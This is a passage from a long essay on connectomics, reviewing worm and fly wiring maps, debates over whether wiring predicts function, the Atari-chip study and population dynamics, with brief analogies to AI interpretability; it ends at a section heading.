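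The models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly narrower. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* joins the connectome to neural dynamics and a body in order to identify pathways from sensation to movement, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* puts a small worm simulation on a brain-inspired chip. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, return to the neurons that choose between forward and backward movement. They simulate 15 of them with an equation that makes it easy to see what the connectome supplies:

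τ × (rate of change of xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) + β × Σ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σ Aᵢⱼ × max(0, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and f describes the neuron's own tendency to settle into a high or low state. The W terms represent gap junctions, whose relative strengths come from the connectome. The A terms represent chemical synapses. The connectome determines which A terms are zero, while the signs and sizes of the rest come from recordings of real worms, as do the constants τ and β.

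The model switches between forward and backward states in the same seemingly random way as a real worm. Morrison and Young feed in the recorded activity of 112 other neurons instead of simulating them. They also had to leave out two types of neuron strongly linked to movement because the recordings had missed them. Forty years after the laser experiments identified many of these cells, researchers are still working out how they jointly produce a decision. None of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in 2025 included neuropeptides.

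### Fitting the wiring to the activity

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow argue in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024) that the wiring diagram may be a better predictor than Randi and colleagues' result suggests, if the missing numbers are fitted properly. Leifer was also last author on Randi's atlas, so the two papers don't come from rival groups.

In their simple model, each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity, plus noise, and a weight can differ from zero only where the connectome has a synapse. They fitted the weights to recordings in which experimenters had stimulated neurons with light. They then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with recordings from worms they had left out of the fitting. Real responses vary between trials and between animals, so no model can match them perfectly.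 The model matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. It also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing the signal through other neurons.

The most telling result came from a control in which Creamer and colleagues shuffled the connectome, keeping the number of connections but changing which neurons they joined. The shuffled model did much worse, so the original model's success depended on the actual wiring and not just on having plenty of weights to adjust. Mi, Xu and colleagues had already found in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* (2022) that a model with the worm's wiring predicted the activity of withheld neurons better than models without it. Researchers have built connectome-constrained models of the fly on the same principle.

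The fitted wiring did well here but poorly in Randi's test, which may be because the two groups fitted different models and scored them differently. The 92% is also relative to how reproducible the responses were, so if reproducibility was low, the prediction could still be modest.

Adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve the model, which is harder to explain given how clearly RID appears to signal without wires. Pairs of neurons that signal this way may be too few to affect an average score. Alternatively, the fitted weights may already reflect some of the peptide signals, since most wired pairs may exchange peptides as well. In that case the model could predict well while attributing part of the effect to the wrong mechanism.

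The connectome helped a model make predictions only after researchers had stimulated neurons one by one and recorded the results. Haspel and colleagues want to do this for the entire nervous system. They would measure how the output of every neuron and muscle cell depends on its inputs, then use the results to build a simulated worm that has to behave correctly under new stimuli and perturbations. In their test on an artificial network of 100 neurons, adding perturbations reduced prediction errors far more than recording for longer did.

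They estimate that the real experiment would take about 900,000 seconds of recording (250 hours, which they misstate as 250 days), for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One automated setup could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so it would need just under two years. The plan leaves out learning, which is too slow for such short experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues found no public funding proposal for it, so there is no price to compare with the $5 million for the original map.

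## The dispute over wiring and the study of neural populations, 2004 to 2021

Long before anyone stimulated the worm's neurons one by one, neuroscientists were arguing about how much they could learn from a wiring diagram. Much of the argument drew on an even smaller circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Biologists had worked out its connections with electrodes decades earlier, and its output is easy to measure because the neurons fire in regular rhythms.

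### One rhythm from many circuits

The fastest of these, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every 1.5 seconds. A group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst that inhibits two kinds of follower neuron, LP and PY. When the burst ends, the followers fire on the rebound, LP first and PY slightly later, and then the pacemaker group fires again.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set its neurons and synapses to get this rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, they cut the circuit down to three model neurons joined by seven inhibitory synapses. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths, and the three onto PY could take any of six. The weakest setting was no synapse at all, and the strongest practically fixed the voltage of the receiving cell. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of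 PY, which differed in their ion channels. They simulated every combination:

5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits

About four million of these circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept a circuit only if it was within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15, which left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

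The surviving circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged in strength from absent to the maximum. The exception, the synapse from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal. Even among circuits that matched each other within 10% on every feature, most synapses covered the full range. The settings still mattered, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed, but the effect of each setting depended on the others, because a strong synapse in one place could make up for a weak one elsewhere.

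This result mainly concerns inferring wiring from activity. It shows that someone who has only recorded the rhythm cannot work out the synapses behind it. If anything, that is a reason to examine the synapses directly rather than an argument against connectomes.

In a less famous result from the same simulations, Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons. In one, LP fires continuously and silences the other two neurons. In another, the followers burst in the wrong order, and in a third the rhythm is normal. This result is worse for connectomics than the more famous one, because even a perfect list of the synapses and their strengths would not distinguish these circuits. They differed in their ion channels, which a connectome does not record. The title of a later simulation study of the circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes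 in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, suggests that this missing information may matter more than what a connectome does record.

These findings all come from simple models. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own recordings and simulations to question whether real circuits vary so much, and whether a database of simulated circuits can answer that question. An animal's circuit also has to keep working when hormones and other chemicals change its neurons, and Prinz and colleagues accept that this requirement could rule out many of their 452,516 solutions.

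### Several circuits in one diagram

Those chemicals, called neuromodulators, create another problem for anyone trying to read function from wiring. They can silence or strengthen a synapse, and can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. The crab's ganglion also produces a slower rhythm that works the teeth inside the stomach, and many of its neurons switch between the two rhythms. The anatomy stays the same throughout, so one wiring diagram contains several possible circuits, and the neuromodulators present determine which one is active.

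Many pairs of neurons are also linked by more than one route, and the routes can have opposite effects. In one simulated network of five neurons, the central neuron could follow the rhythm of either a fast pair or a slow pair. Weakening any one of three sets of synapses switched it from one rhythm to the other. A researcher therefore could not tell from the switch which synapses had changed, or predict the rhythm from the anatomy alone.

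The worm's wiring is similarly ambiguous. A sensory neuron called ADL detects a pheromone, a chemical signal from other worms. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. The map includes both sets of connections, but their anatomy doesn't show which will have the stronger effect on the worm's behavior.

Even the touch circuit, the wiring diagram's best success, was hard to work out from the diagram alone. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but the worm's response depends on only one of those classes, which receives two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touch on the head, the important connection consists of two synapses out of 58. Ranking the targets by number of synapses would probably have identified the wrong ones.

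Vertebrate nervous systems are no easier to understand from their wiring. Around dawn, some cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes gap junctions and shifts the whole retina from night vision to day vision, but its connectome would look much the same at noon and at midnight.

### What the defenders claimed

The best-known defender of connectomes was Sebastian Seung, then a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cook's *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain* reports his argument that a map of a human connectome would capture a person's essence, including every memory and skill. In April 2012 he debated connectomes at Columbia University with Anthony Movshon, who studies vision. According to NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), Seung began by retreating from his bigger claims.

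In *Reading the Book of Memory*, Seung (2009) made a more modest and much better technical case, proposing to use a connectome to test theories that neuroscientists already had. His main example was HVC, a brain area that a male zebra finch needs to sing. The bird repeats a phrase lasting up to a second, and each neuron of one type in HVC fires a single burst per phrase, at the same point each time to within a millisecond. In one theory, these neurons form a chain in which each group sets off the next.

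The neurons are scattered around HVC in no obvious order, so nobody can see a chain by looking. But suppose a map of four neurons shows connections from 3 to 1, from 1 to 4, and from 4 to 2. If we write the neurons in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, every connection runs one step forward. Seung proposed having a computer search for such an order among all the neurons. If the theory is right, there should be an order in which nearly all connections are short and point the same way, and that order should predict when each neuron fires during the song, whereas if the connections are random, no such order should exist. He tried the method on a small artificial network with some wrong connections mixed in, and it recovered the chain well enough to be visible.

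This would be a real prediction of activity from wiring. It also gives a reason to map the wiring completely, because a chain with some stray connections becomes undetectable when too many of its true connections are missing. However, the prediction needs a theory of what the wiring is for, and a method for finding chains will not find other patterns of wiring.

Seung also described how the test could fail. If every neuron connected to every other and most connections were too weak to matter, a list of connections would reveal almost nothing about function. Weak synapses running in the opposite direction could obscure a chain of strong ones. He hoped to address this by estimating each synapse's strength from its size, although for the crab's ganglion, knowing the strengths would still not have been enough.

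Jeff Lichtman, the Harvard neuroscientist who later reviewed the field with Jain, made a simpler argument for maps. In Knowable Magazine's *Mapping the brain to understand the mind* (2022), he points out that neurons, unlike other cells, send signals over long distances to particular partners, so nobody can understand what a neuron does without knowing where its axon goes. When asked why scientists still do not fully understand the worm after four decades with its connectome, he called the criticism unfair. He said that worm biologists use the map all the time, and that comparing maps of worms at eight stages of development had given them new ideas. Young worms have many feedback connections, while in older worms signals run more directly from the senses to the muscles. Lichtman suggests that young worms check their answer before acting and older ones just act, though the maps alone cannot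 confirm this.

He also told Knowable Magazine that in the near term he expected neuroscientists to be able to describe the brain but not to explain or control it. He compared them to the naturalists who catalogued unfamiliar species in the hope that understanding would come later.

Seung and Lichtman were both close to the position of *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, that wiring is probably necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Much of the evidence from crabs and worms does not count against their view, because it shows that wiring is insufficient, which Seung's 2009 paper and Lichtman's interview had more or less granted.

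*Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021) criticized a proposal to map a whole mouse brain because its proponents had calculated the size of the job in detail but apparently saw no need for conceptual work. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply this criticism to AI in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They repeat the verdict that brain-mapping efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", and give two reasons. The first is that parts of a brain rarely match up one to one with the steps of a mental process. The second is that researchers who claim to start without theories still have to choose which parts to study.

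Both reasons are sensible, but their example, the Human Connectome Project, is a poor one. The project used brain scanners to trace large bundles of fibres in living people, and the scans could not show individual neurons, let alone synapses. Any shortcomings of the project are therefore weak evidence about maps made with electron microscopes, and another project would probably be a better precedent for AI.

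*A Student's Guide to Neural Circuit Tracing* (2019) describes the controversy as unresolved and notes that scientists once had similar doubts about the Human Genome Project. That comparison is only somewhat encouraging for connectomics, since mistaken doubts about one large project do not show that doubts about another are mistaken.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

One difficulty in all these disputes is that nobody knows what a full explanation of a brain would look like. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying a chip from an old Atari games console as if it were an animal. Seol cites this microprocessor as a warning to AI researchers.

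Hobbyists had already mapped the chip by a procedure much like connectomics. They dissolved its casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon, and used software and human labelling to identify 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. A transistor is a simple switch whose behaviour engineers know exactly, so the chip's connectome was enough to build a simulation that ran real games, a complete success by the standard of prediction.

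Engineers can also explain how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. It saves the result and reads the next instruction. The arithmetic unit consists of adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods of neuroscience would produce anything like this explanation.

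They simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. Nobody was playing, so the chip ran only the start of each game. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons send.

They first applied an algorithm to the wiring diagram of one region to sort its transistors into types by their connections. It found some meaningful groups, such as transistors that store information. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the chip processes instructions.

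Then they disabled the transistors one at a time by locking each in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one. (These add up to 3,511, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.) The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a part can be necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, because the others don't need it while starting up. A neuroscientist who got this result in an animal might be tempted to conclude that some cells were dedicated to a single behavior.

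The remaining analyses used the chip's activity:

- Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show had anything directly to do with brightness.
- In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet the group as a whole was far from independent. Recordings from real neurons look similar, although the chip's parts interact in a very simple way.
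- Activity averaged over a region showed rhythms like brain waves. They were by-products of the computation and did nothing.
- A method called Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It found some true influences, but it missed one in *Pitfall* and reported a false one in *Donkey Kong*.

The last analysis, dimensionality reduction, matters most for the argument from precedent. Researchers who record many neurons often use it to summarise their joint activity with a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The method therefore found real variables, but it didn't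 reveal instructions, registers or adders, and a researcher who didn't already know about the clock would have had trouble telling the clock signal from a by-product.

### What the chip counts against

Jonas and Kording's analyses failed to explain the chip even with complete and perfect data. This is good evidence that more data will not produce an explanation by itself, which is a risk for any project that plans to make a map before working out how to interpret it.

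However, the chip study does not support population-level approaches. Only one of its seven analyses concerned the wiring. Five used activity, and several of those were population-style statistics, which are supposed to outperform wiring maps. Anyone who cites the study as a reason to study patterns across many units has to explain why that approach worked so badly here. Seol avoids this inconsistency by being just as sceptical of probes.

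The study also didn't try the bottom-up approach in its most promising form. A chip engineer with the same wiring diagram would look for groups of transistors that form a logic gate, then for groups of gates that form an adder, and work upwards, rather than run a clustering algorithm on it. Engineers do reverse-engineer chips this way, and it works because they already have a theory of which parts a digital chip is likely to contain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. The study had the chip's wiring and activity but lacked a good idea of what to look for, and neuroscientists have few ideas that good about the brain.

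Jonas and Kording's study also has limits. They describe their use of the methods as naive, and they recorded only the opening seconds of three games. They chose six signals because that number looked most interpretable, and their method could find only simple additive patterns. They also see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains than on chips, which seems too strong. A chip depends on exact signals in particular wires, while in many brain areas large numbers of neurons carry overlapping information, so a summary of the whole group might lose much less.

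### Activity as a path through space

The critics of connectomes had mostly argued that wiring was not sufficient. Researchers who studied neural populations went further and suggested that for some purposes it might not be necessary either.

Their basic tool is the neural state space, in which each neuron has its own axis and the population's joint activity is a single point. Take three neurons, A, B and C, and suppose that they fire at these rates, in spikes per second, at four successive moments:

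| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

After the fourth moment, the sequence repeats. C always equals A + B − 10, so all four points lie on a plane in the three-dimensional space, and we can describe the population with A and B alone. On a graph with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis, the state moves anticlockwise around the point (10, 10) and returns to where it started. This loop appears only when the neurons are considered together, because each neuron's activity by itself only rises and falls.

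In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Mark Churchland and colleagues reported loops like this in monkeys. They recorded from the motor cortex, the part of the brain most directly involved in controlling movement, while the monkeys reached for targets. The firing of individual neurons rose and fell several times during a single reach, which didn't fit well with the idea that each neuron stands for a direction or a muscle. The researchers also treated the neurons as one population and looked for the plane in which its state rotated most clearly. In that plane, the state rotated in the same direction for different reaches, even though the arm itself did not move in circles. Where the rotation started depended on how the monkey had prepared for the movement.

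They did this without a wiring diagram; no connectome of a monkey's motor cortex existed. The result also made sense of neurons that had been hard to interpret one at a time. But a method that searches for rotation may find it too easily. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues objected in 2019 that neurons will trace a loop whenever they peak one after another, as A and B do in the table. Churchland and colleagues had compared their data with simulated neurons that encoded features of the movement, and the simulated activity did not rotate in the same consistent way. So the loops probably reflect something real about motor cortex, though what produces them is less clear.

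Population activity has practical uses even when nobody can explain it. A brain-computer interface records from a person's brain and translates the activity into commands for a machine. In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (2021), Francis Willett and colleagues recorded from two small grids of electrodes in the motor cortex of a man paralysed from the neck down while he imagined writing letters by hand. They trained an artificial neural network to recognise each letter from the combined activity. He typed 90 characters a minute with about 94% accuracy before autocorrection.

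What engineers usually call neural control was, in this case, the man's control of a computer, not anyone's control of his brain. As evidence of functional understanding, the result counts as prediction, because the network predicts the intended letter from activity it hasn't seen before. The network is a very impressive probe, but deliberately changing what a brain does would require putting signals in as well as reading them out.

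### Two views of explanation

David Barack and John Krakauer turned this way of working into a claim about how to explain the mind. *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021) contrasts the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views, which Mineault and colleagues later used to describe research on AI. On the Sherringtonian view, explaining a mental ability means identifying the neurons involved, how they connect, and what each one computes, as in the explanation of the worm's touch response. On the Hopfieldian view, it means describing a space of possible population states and how the brain moves through it or transforms one such space into another. Neurons and synapses make the movement possible but are not part of the explanation.

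Barack and Krakauer think that the Hopfieldian view is more promising for cognition. Researchers in representation engineering later adopted the same view for artificial networks. The stomach circuit gives the view some support, since hundreds of thousands of different simulated circuits produced the same rhythm. A description of the path that the activity follows explains what those circuits have in common better than a list of one circuit's synapses does.

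In another example, Vilas and colleagues report that speech researchers made progress on how the brain divides a stream of sound into segments by setting aside the connections between neurons and studying the rhythms of large groups of them. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied also had rhythms, but they were irrelevant. The speech researchers had an advantage over Jonas and Kording because they already had a theory that the brain must divide speech into segments, so they could look for a rhythm that would do this.

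A serious objection to population descriptions is that they can leave the mechanism unidentified. The loop in the table could arise because A excites B and B inhibits A. In that case, each neuron's distance from its average rate of 10 follows a simple rule:

next B = current A

next A = −(current B)

At moment 1, A is 5 above average and B is average. The rule predicts that at moment 2, A will be average and B will be 5 above average. This matches the table, as do the rule's predictions for the other moments. But the path through state space would be identical if A and B were unconnected and both driven by unrecorded neurons elsewhere. Neither analyzing these four points nor recording the same loop for another year could distinguish the two mechanisms.

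Perturbing A could show whether A drives B or both neurons respond to outside input. Suppose an experimenter raises A from 15 to 20 at moment 1. If A drives B, B will reach 20 at the next moment instead of 15. If both respond to outside input, B will reach 15 as usual. A wiring diagram would also help by showing whether A connects to B, although that connection might have no effect, like the worm's silent synapses.

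Population recordings often lack the information needed to follow up such questions. *Sequencing the Connectome* (2012) argues that standard recordings do not identify the neurons, so researchers treat them as interchangeable "units" and attribute differences between neighbours to chance. If A and B are two anonymous units among hundreds, nobody can later find out what connects them.

Someone who holds the Hopfieldian view can reply that the loop was what needed explaining and that its source is a detail. That is reasonable as long as the network is left alone, but much less so when someone wants to predict the effect of a drug, an injury or a deliberate change, because two circuits that follow the same path in normal conditions may respond quite differently. In the simplest case, cutting the connection from A to B would destroy the loop if A drives B, but a circuit without that connection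 would have nothing to cut.

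## Mapping the fruit fly, 2008 to 2026

Brenner passed over the fruit fly partly because it had too many neurons. At the worm project's pace of one neuron every 18 days, mapping the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain would have taken nearly 7,000 years. But flies navigate, court each other and form long-term memories, and biologists had studied their neurons far more closely than anyone had studied the worm's before 1986. In the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome*, Jain says fly researchers, unlike the first users of the worm's map, "had questions they wanted to answer using that data".

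### Automated tracing and its errors

In the mid-2000s, Winfried Denk and colleagues in Heidelberg automated the slicing and imaging of brain tissue. Around the same time, Jain and Srinivas Turaga, in Seung's laboratory, began training artificial neural networks to trace neurons through the images.

These networks make false merges, which fuse two neurons, and false splits, which cut one neuron into pieces. A project manager showed a Simons Foundation reporter two neurons chosen at random. One had two cell bodies, an obvious merge. The other was missing part of its dendrites, and the manager found the missing branches next to the break and attached them.

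Software that makes fewer splits tends to make more merges. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) measured this on their own data in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. Their software first traced fibres cautiously. It followed a fibre correctly for 163 micrometres on average, and only 0.25% of the total fibre length was in fragments containing a false merge. A second stage joined the fragments aggressively, which raised the average to 585 micrometres but also raised the share of fibre length in fragments containing a false merge to 27.6%.

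Earlier teams had gone to great lengths to avoid merges because they were so hard to undo. Scheffer and colleagues could tolerate them because they had a better editing tool. When someone saw an oddly shaped neuron, they could mark a few points that belonged to different cells, and the software would immediately recut the shape.

### Half a brain in 2020

Scheffer and colleagues worked mainly at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and at Google. Their map, the hemibrain, covers about half of the fly's central brain and contains around 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. Proofreading took more than 50 person-years over about two calendar years.

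The software found over 60 million synaptic receiving sites, too many to check by hand. At 1,000 a day, one person would have needed more than 230 working years. Instead, people labeled synapses in sample blocks, and the team used these labels to train and test the software.

Completeness varied widely by region. In the stalk of the mushroom body, a centre for learning, they traced the neurons on both sides of 85% of the synapses, compared with 16% in the least complete region they list.

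Still, the map was useful almost immediately. Finding a neuron's partners had often taken months of genetic or tracing work, but now anyone could look them up on a website in seconds. The site soon had more than 1,700 registered users.

### A larva and a whole adult brain

The first complete map of an insect's brain came from a newly hatched larva. *The connectome of an insect brain* (2023) explains that the larva was chosen because it behaves in varied ways but has a brain small enough to reconstruct in a reasonable time. The map has 548,000 synapses and 3,016 neurons, about ten times as many neurons as the worm has.

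Davi Bock's group at Janelia imaged the entire brain of an adult female fly and released the images in 2018. Many laboratories used them to trace the circuits they studied by hand. Seung and Mala Murthy, both at Princeton, then segmented the whole brain automatically and put the draft online for other people to correct. They called the project FlyWire.

According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), fly researchers did most of the correcting at first, fixing the neurons they were studying. Paid teams organised from Princeton and Cambridge later corrected most of the rest, with help from a company in the Philippines and another in Switzerland. The project also invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which people trace neurons. Newcomers practised on a copy of the data so that their mistakes would not affect the original,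 and the professionals each worked through an average of more than 200 practice cells.

The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated the labour from the number of corrections:

3,013,513 edits × 79 seconds ≈ 66,000 hours ≈ 33 person-years of 2,000 hours

The 79 seconds is an average from a sample of timed tasks, so the total is rough. Even so, the whole brain seems to have taken less proofreading than the hemibrain, though its images were no better. The hemibrain team had paid for a slower, more expensive kind of microscopy partly because its images were easier to segment, but Dorkenwald and colleagues report that better software had since eliminated that advantage.

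They also had experts recheck 826 randomly chosen neurons, and the original versions were 99.2% accurate by volume. That score mostly reflects the thick branches, which hold most of a neuron's volume, while most of the sites where it receives signals are on thin twigs. Proofreaders attached only 44.7% of receiving sites to a neuron. Raising that to 50% would mean examining more than 700,000 further fragments.

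Missing synapses affect strong connections much less than weak ones. If each synapse independently had a 40% chance of being mapped, a connection made of one synapse would be missed 60% of the time, and a connection made of ten would be missed entirely only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The real chance of missing a ten-synapse connection is probably somewhat higher, because synapses on the same lost twig disappear together. Most of the paper's analyses ignore connections with fewer than five synapses, mainly to exclude false detections.

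### Brain and nerve cord together

The circuits that move a fly's legs and wings are in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, so a map of the brain alone leaves them out. Two projects have now each mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. Finch reports in *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons* that a team from Harvard, Boston Children's Hospital and Princeton published its map of a female fly in *Nature* in June 2026.

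The other project mapped a male fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025) dissected hundreds of flies, X-rayed the 44 most promising specimens and picked one. They cut it into 66 slabs, which seven microscopes imaged over 13 months. The map has 166,691 neurons.

Twenty-nine proofreaders corrected it in stages:

1. They attached stray cell bodies to their neurons.
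2. They cut apart the large false merges.
3. They joined the big fragments until each neuron had its main branches.
4. They attached smaller fragments, partly by answering yes or no to joins that the software proposed.
5. They looked at whole neurons, often next to others of the same type, for anything odd.

The team then trained a program called AutoProof on the proofreaders' yes-or-no decisions and ran it on fragments too small to be worth proofreading by hand. It made about 200,000 joins without anyone checking them individually, at an estimated error rate of 3%. That saved about four person-years of work but added only 1.3 percentage points to the share of complete connections.

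Published accounts of how long the male map took can look contradictory because they measure different things. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* mentions a year, which is the imaging time. Berg and colleagues report that proofreading took three calendar years and 44 person-years. (Twenty-nine people working full time for three years would total 87 person-years, so many of them presumably joined late or had other work.) MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) gives "44 years of human labour" for the whole reconstruction, although the estimate covers only the proofreading team. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals*, say only that it was a "years-long project". The end date is also ambiguous, since HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous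 system* (2025) announced the map 11 months before *Cell* published the paper in September 2026.

The software detected about 312 million connections, and Berg and colleagues identified the neurons on both sides of 40.1% of them, or about 125 million. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, reports a similar figure of 124 million, but also wrongly says that scientists mapped "every connection".

### The price of a fly

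If a person-year is 2,000 hours, the three adult maps with published labour figures compare as follows.

| Map | Neurons | Proofreading | Time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | about 25,000 | over 50 person-years | about 4 hours |
| FlyWire female brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years | 28 minutes |
| Male brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 32 minutes |

The teams stopped at different levels of completeness, which could explain small differences in the last column but not the drop from hours to minutes.

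FlyWire lists its funders and grant numbers on its website and UKRI names the funders of the male map, but neither gives any amounts, so the dollar figures here are crude estimates. At an assumed $50 an hour, including overheads, proofreading would have cost about $3.3 million for the FlyWire brain and $4.4 million for the male, not counting imaging, software and scientists' salaries. At the $100 per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues give for recent maps of larval zebrafish, the male fly would have cost about $17 million in all. The true total could be well outside this range, especially if it included the years spent developing the microscopes.

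By these guesses, mapping a fly cost perhaps the same as mapping the worm, or a few times more, for about 500 times as many neurons. The "decades" in the argument from precedent fit the time spent developing the methods, from the mid-2000s onwards, much better than the time spent making any one of these maps.

### Cell types, transmitters and names

A list of 139,255 numbered neurons and their connections is nearly useless for studying hearing, for example, unless researchers can identify the neurons and match them to the ones they have recorded from in the laboratory.

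Researchers therefore sort neurons into cell types. Software first groups neurons with similar shapes, including neurons from different flies. It then compares the types each neuron connects to, which can separate cells that look alike. Experts check the groups, and the improved labels make the next comparison more accurate. The hemibrain had about 5,600 types, roughly half of them new, and the preprint on the male lists 11,691.

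The cell types seem to be stabilizing. When researchers matched the hemibrain to the FlyWire brain, they had to revise over 44% of the cell types. When they matched the male brain to the FlyWire brain, they revised the types of only about 4% of its neurons. The first figure is a percentage of cell types and the second is a percentage of neurons, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

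The second addition was the neurotransmitter, the chemical a neuron releases at its synapses. As with the worm, people could not tell from the images which synapses excite and which inhibit. Researchers trained a network on neurons whose transmitter they already knew from experiments, then had it classify the rest from the image around each synapse. Each neuron gets a single label from the predictions for all its synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues treat acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory, which gives each connection a sign. The labels are still predictions, and some neurons release more than one transmitter. Berg and colleagues had so little data for checking serotonin and octopamine that they mark those predictions as unclear.

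The interpretation of a circuit can depend on whether its synapses excite or inhibit. Experiments had suggested that vPN1 neurons, which respond to courtship song, excite the P1 neurons that promote courtship in males. But vPN1 probably releases GABA, so it should inhibit its targets. Based on the male map, vPN1 likely inhibits a third group of neurons that inhibit P1, so vPN1 releases P1 from inhibition when it fires.

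People outside the core teams did much of the labelling. FlyWire's users contributed 133,700 annotations covering 114,209 neurons, with their names attached so that others could query them. Some users also noticed that the cells entering one asymmetric structure were on the wrong side, which revealed that the images of the whole brain were mirror-reversed. The 33 or 44 person-years don't appear to include this annotation work.

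### How much flies differ

A map of one fly can't show which features are typical of flies and which are peculiar to that individual. Where the hemibrain and FlyWire maps overlap, they largely agree on how many cells each type has and on the strong connections, so one fly is a fair guide to another, at least for strong connections. The main exception is the mushroom body, where the principal neurons vary a lot from fly to fly and some of the wiring is close to random.

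The male connectome made it possible to compare the sexes. Berg and colleagues found 7,205 cell types that look the same in both, 114 that differ in form or number, 262 found only in males and 69 found only in females. The differences are concentrated deep in the brain, while the sensory and motor neurons are mostly alike. For example, neurons called vpoEN have much the same shape and respond to courtship song in both sexes, but they connect to the cells that open the vaginal plate for mating in females and to P1 neurons in males.

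These comparisons rest on one male and two females, one of them incomplete, so mistakes are easy to make. One type of visual neuron appeared on both sides of the FlyWire brain but was missing from the first side of the male's visual system that the team finished. It could have been mistaken for a female-only type until they found it on the other side. The male had apparently failed to grow it on one side. Berg and colleagues estimate that such failures affect under 1% of neurons on each side. If failures on the two sides are independent, both sides will lack the same cell less than 0.01% of the time, so the team required a difference to appear on both sides before attributing it to sex.

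Comparison with the third fly, a male, revealed a different kind of error. Smell-sensing neurons seemed to provide more of the input to the next stage in both the male and the hemibrain, which came from a female, than in the FlyWire female. The difference very likely came from how FlyWire's images were made and segmented, rather than from the flies' sex.

Estimates of how many neurons are affected also vary. The preprint reports that 18% of neurons in the male brain and 8% in the female have significantly different connections. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology's announcement of the final paper gives 12% and 4%. The figures presumably depend a good deal on what the researchers count as a significant difference.

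Some differences between the sexes don't show up in the wiring. Earlier recordings had found that a cell type called LHPV6q1 fires spontaneously at different rates in males and females. Berg and colleagues confidently identified the cell type in the maps and found that its connections were the same in both sexes.

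## Tests of what the fly's wiring diagram can predict, 2015 to 2026

A wiring diagram cannot account for differences like the one in LHPV6q1, but it can predict a lot. Experiments have confirmed predictions from models built from the fly's connectome, and these results are the best evidence against the claim that complete maps delivered little functional understanding. Most of this evidence concerns prediction, but the wiring also helped explain how one circuit tracks which way a fly is facing.

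### The fly's compass

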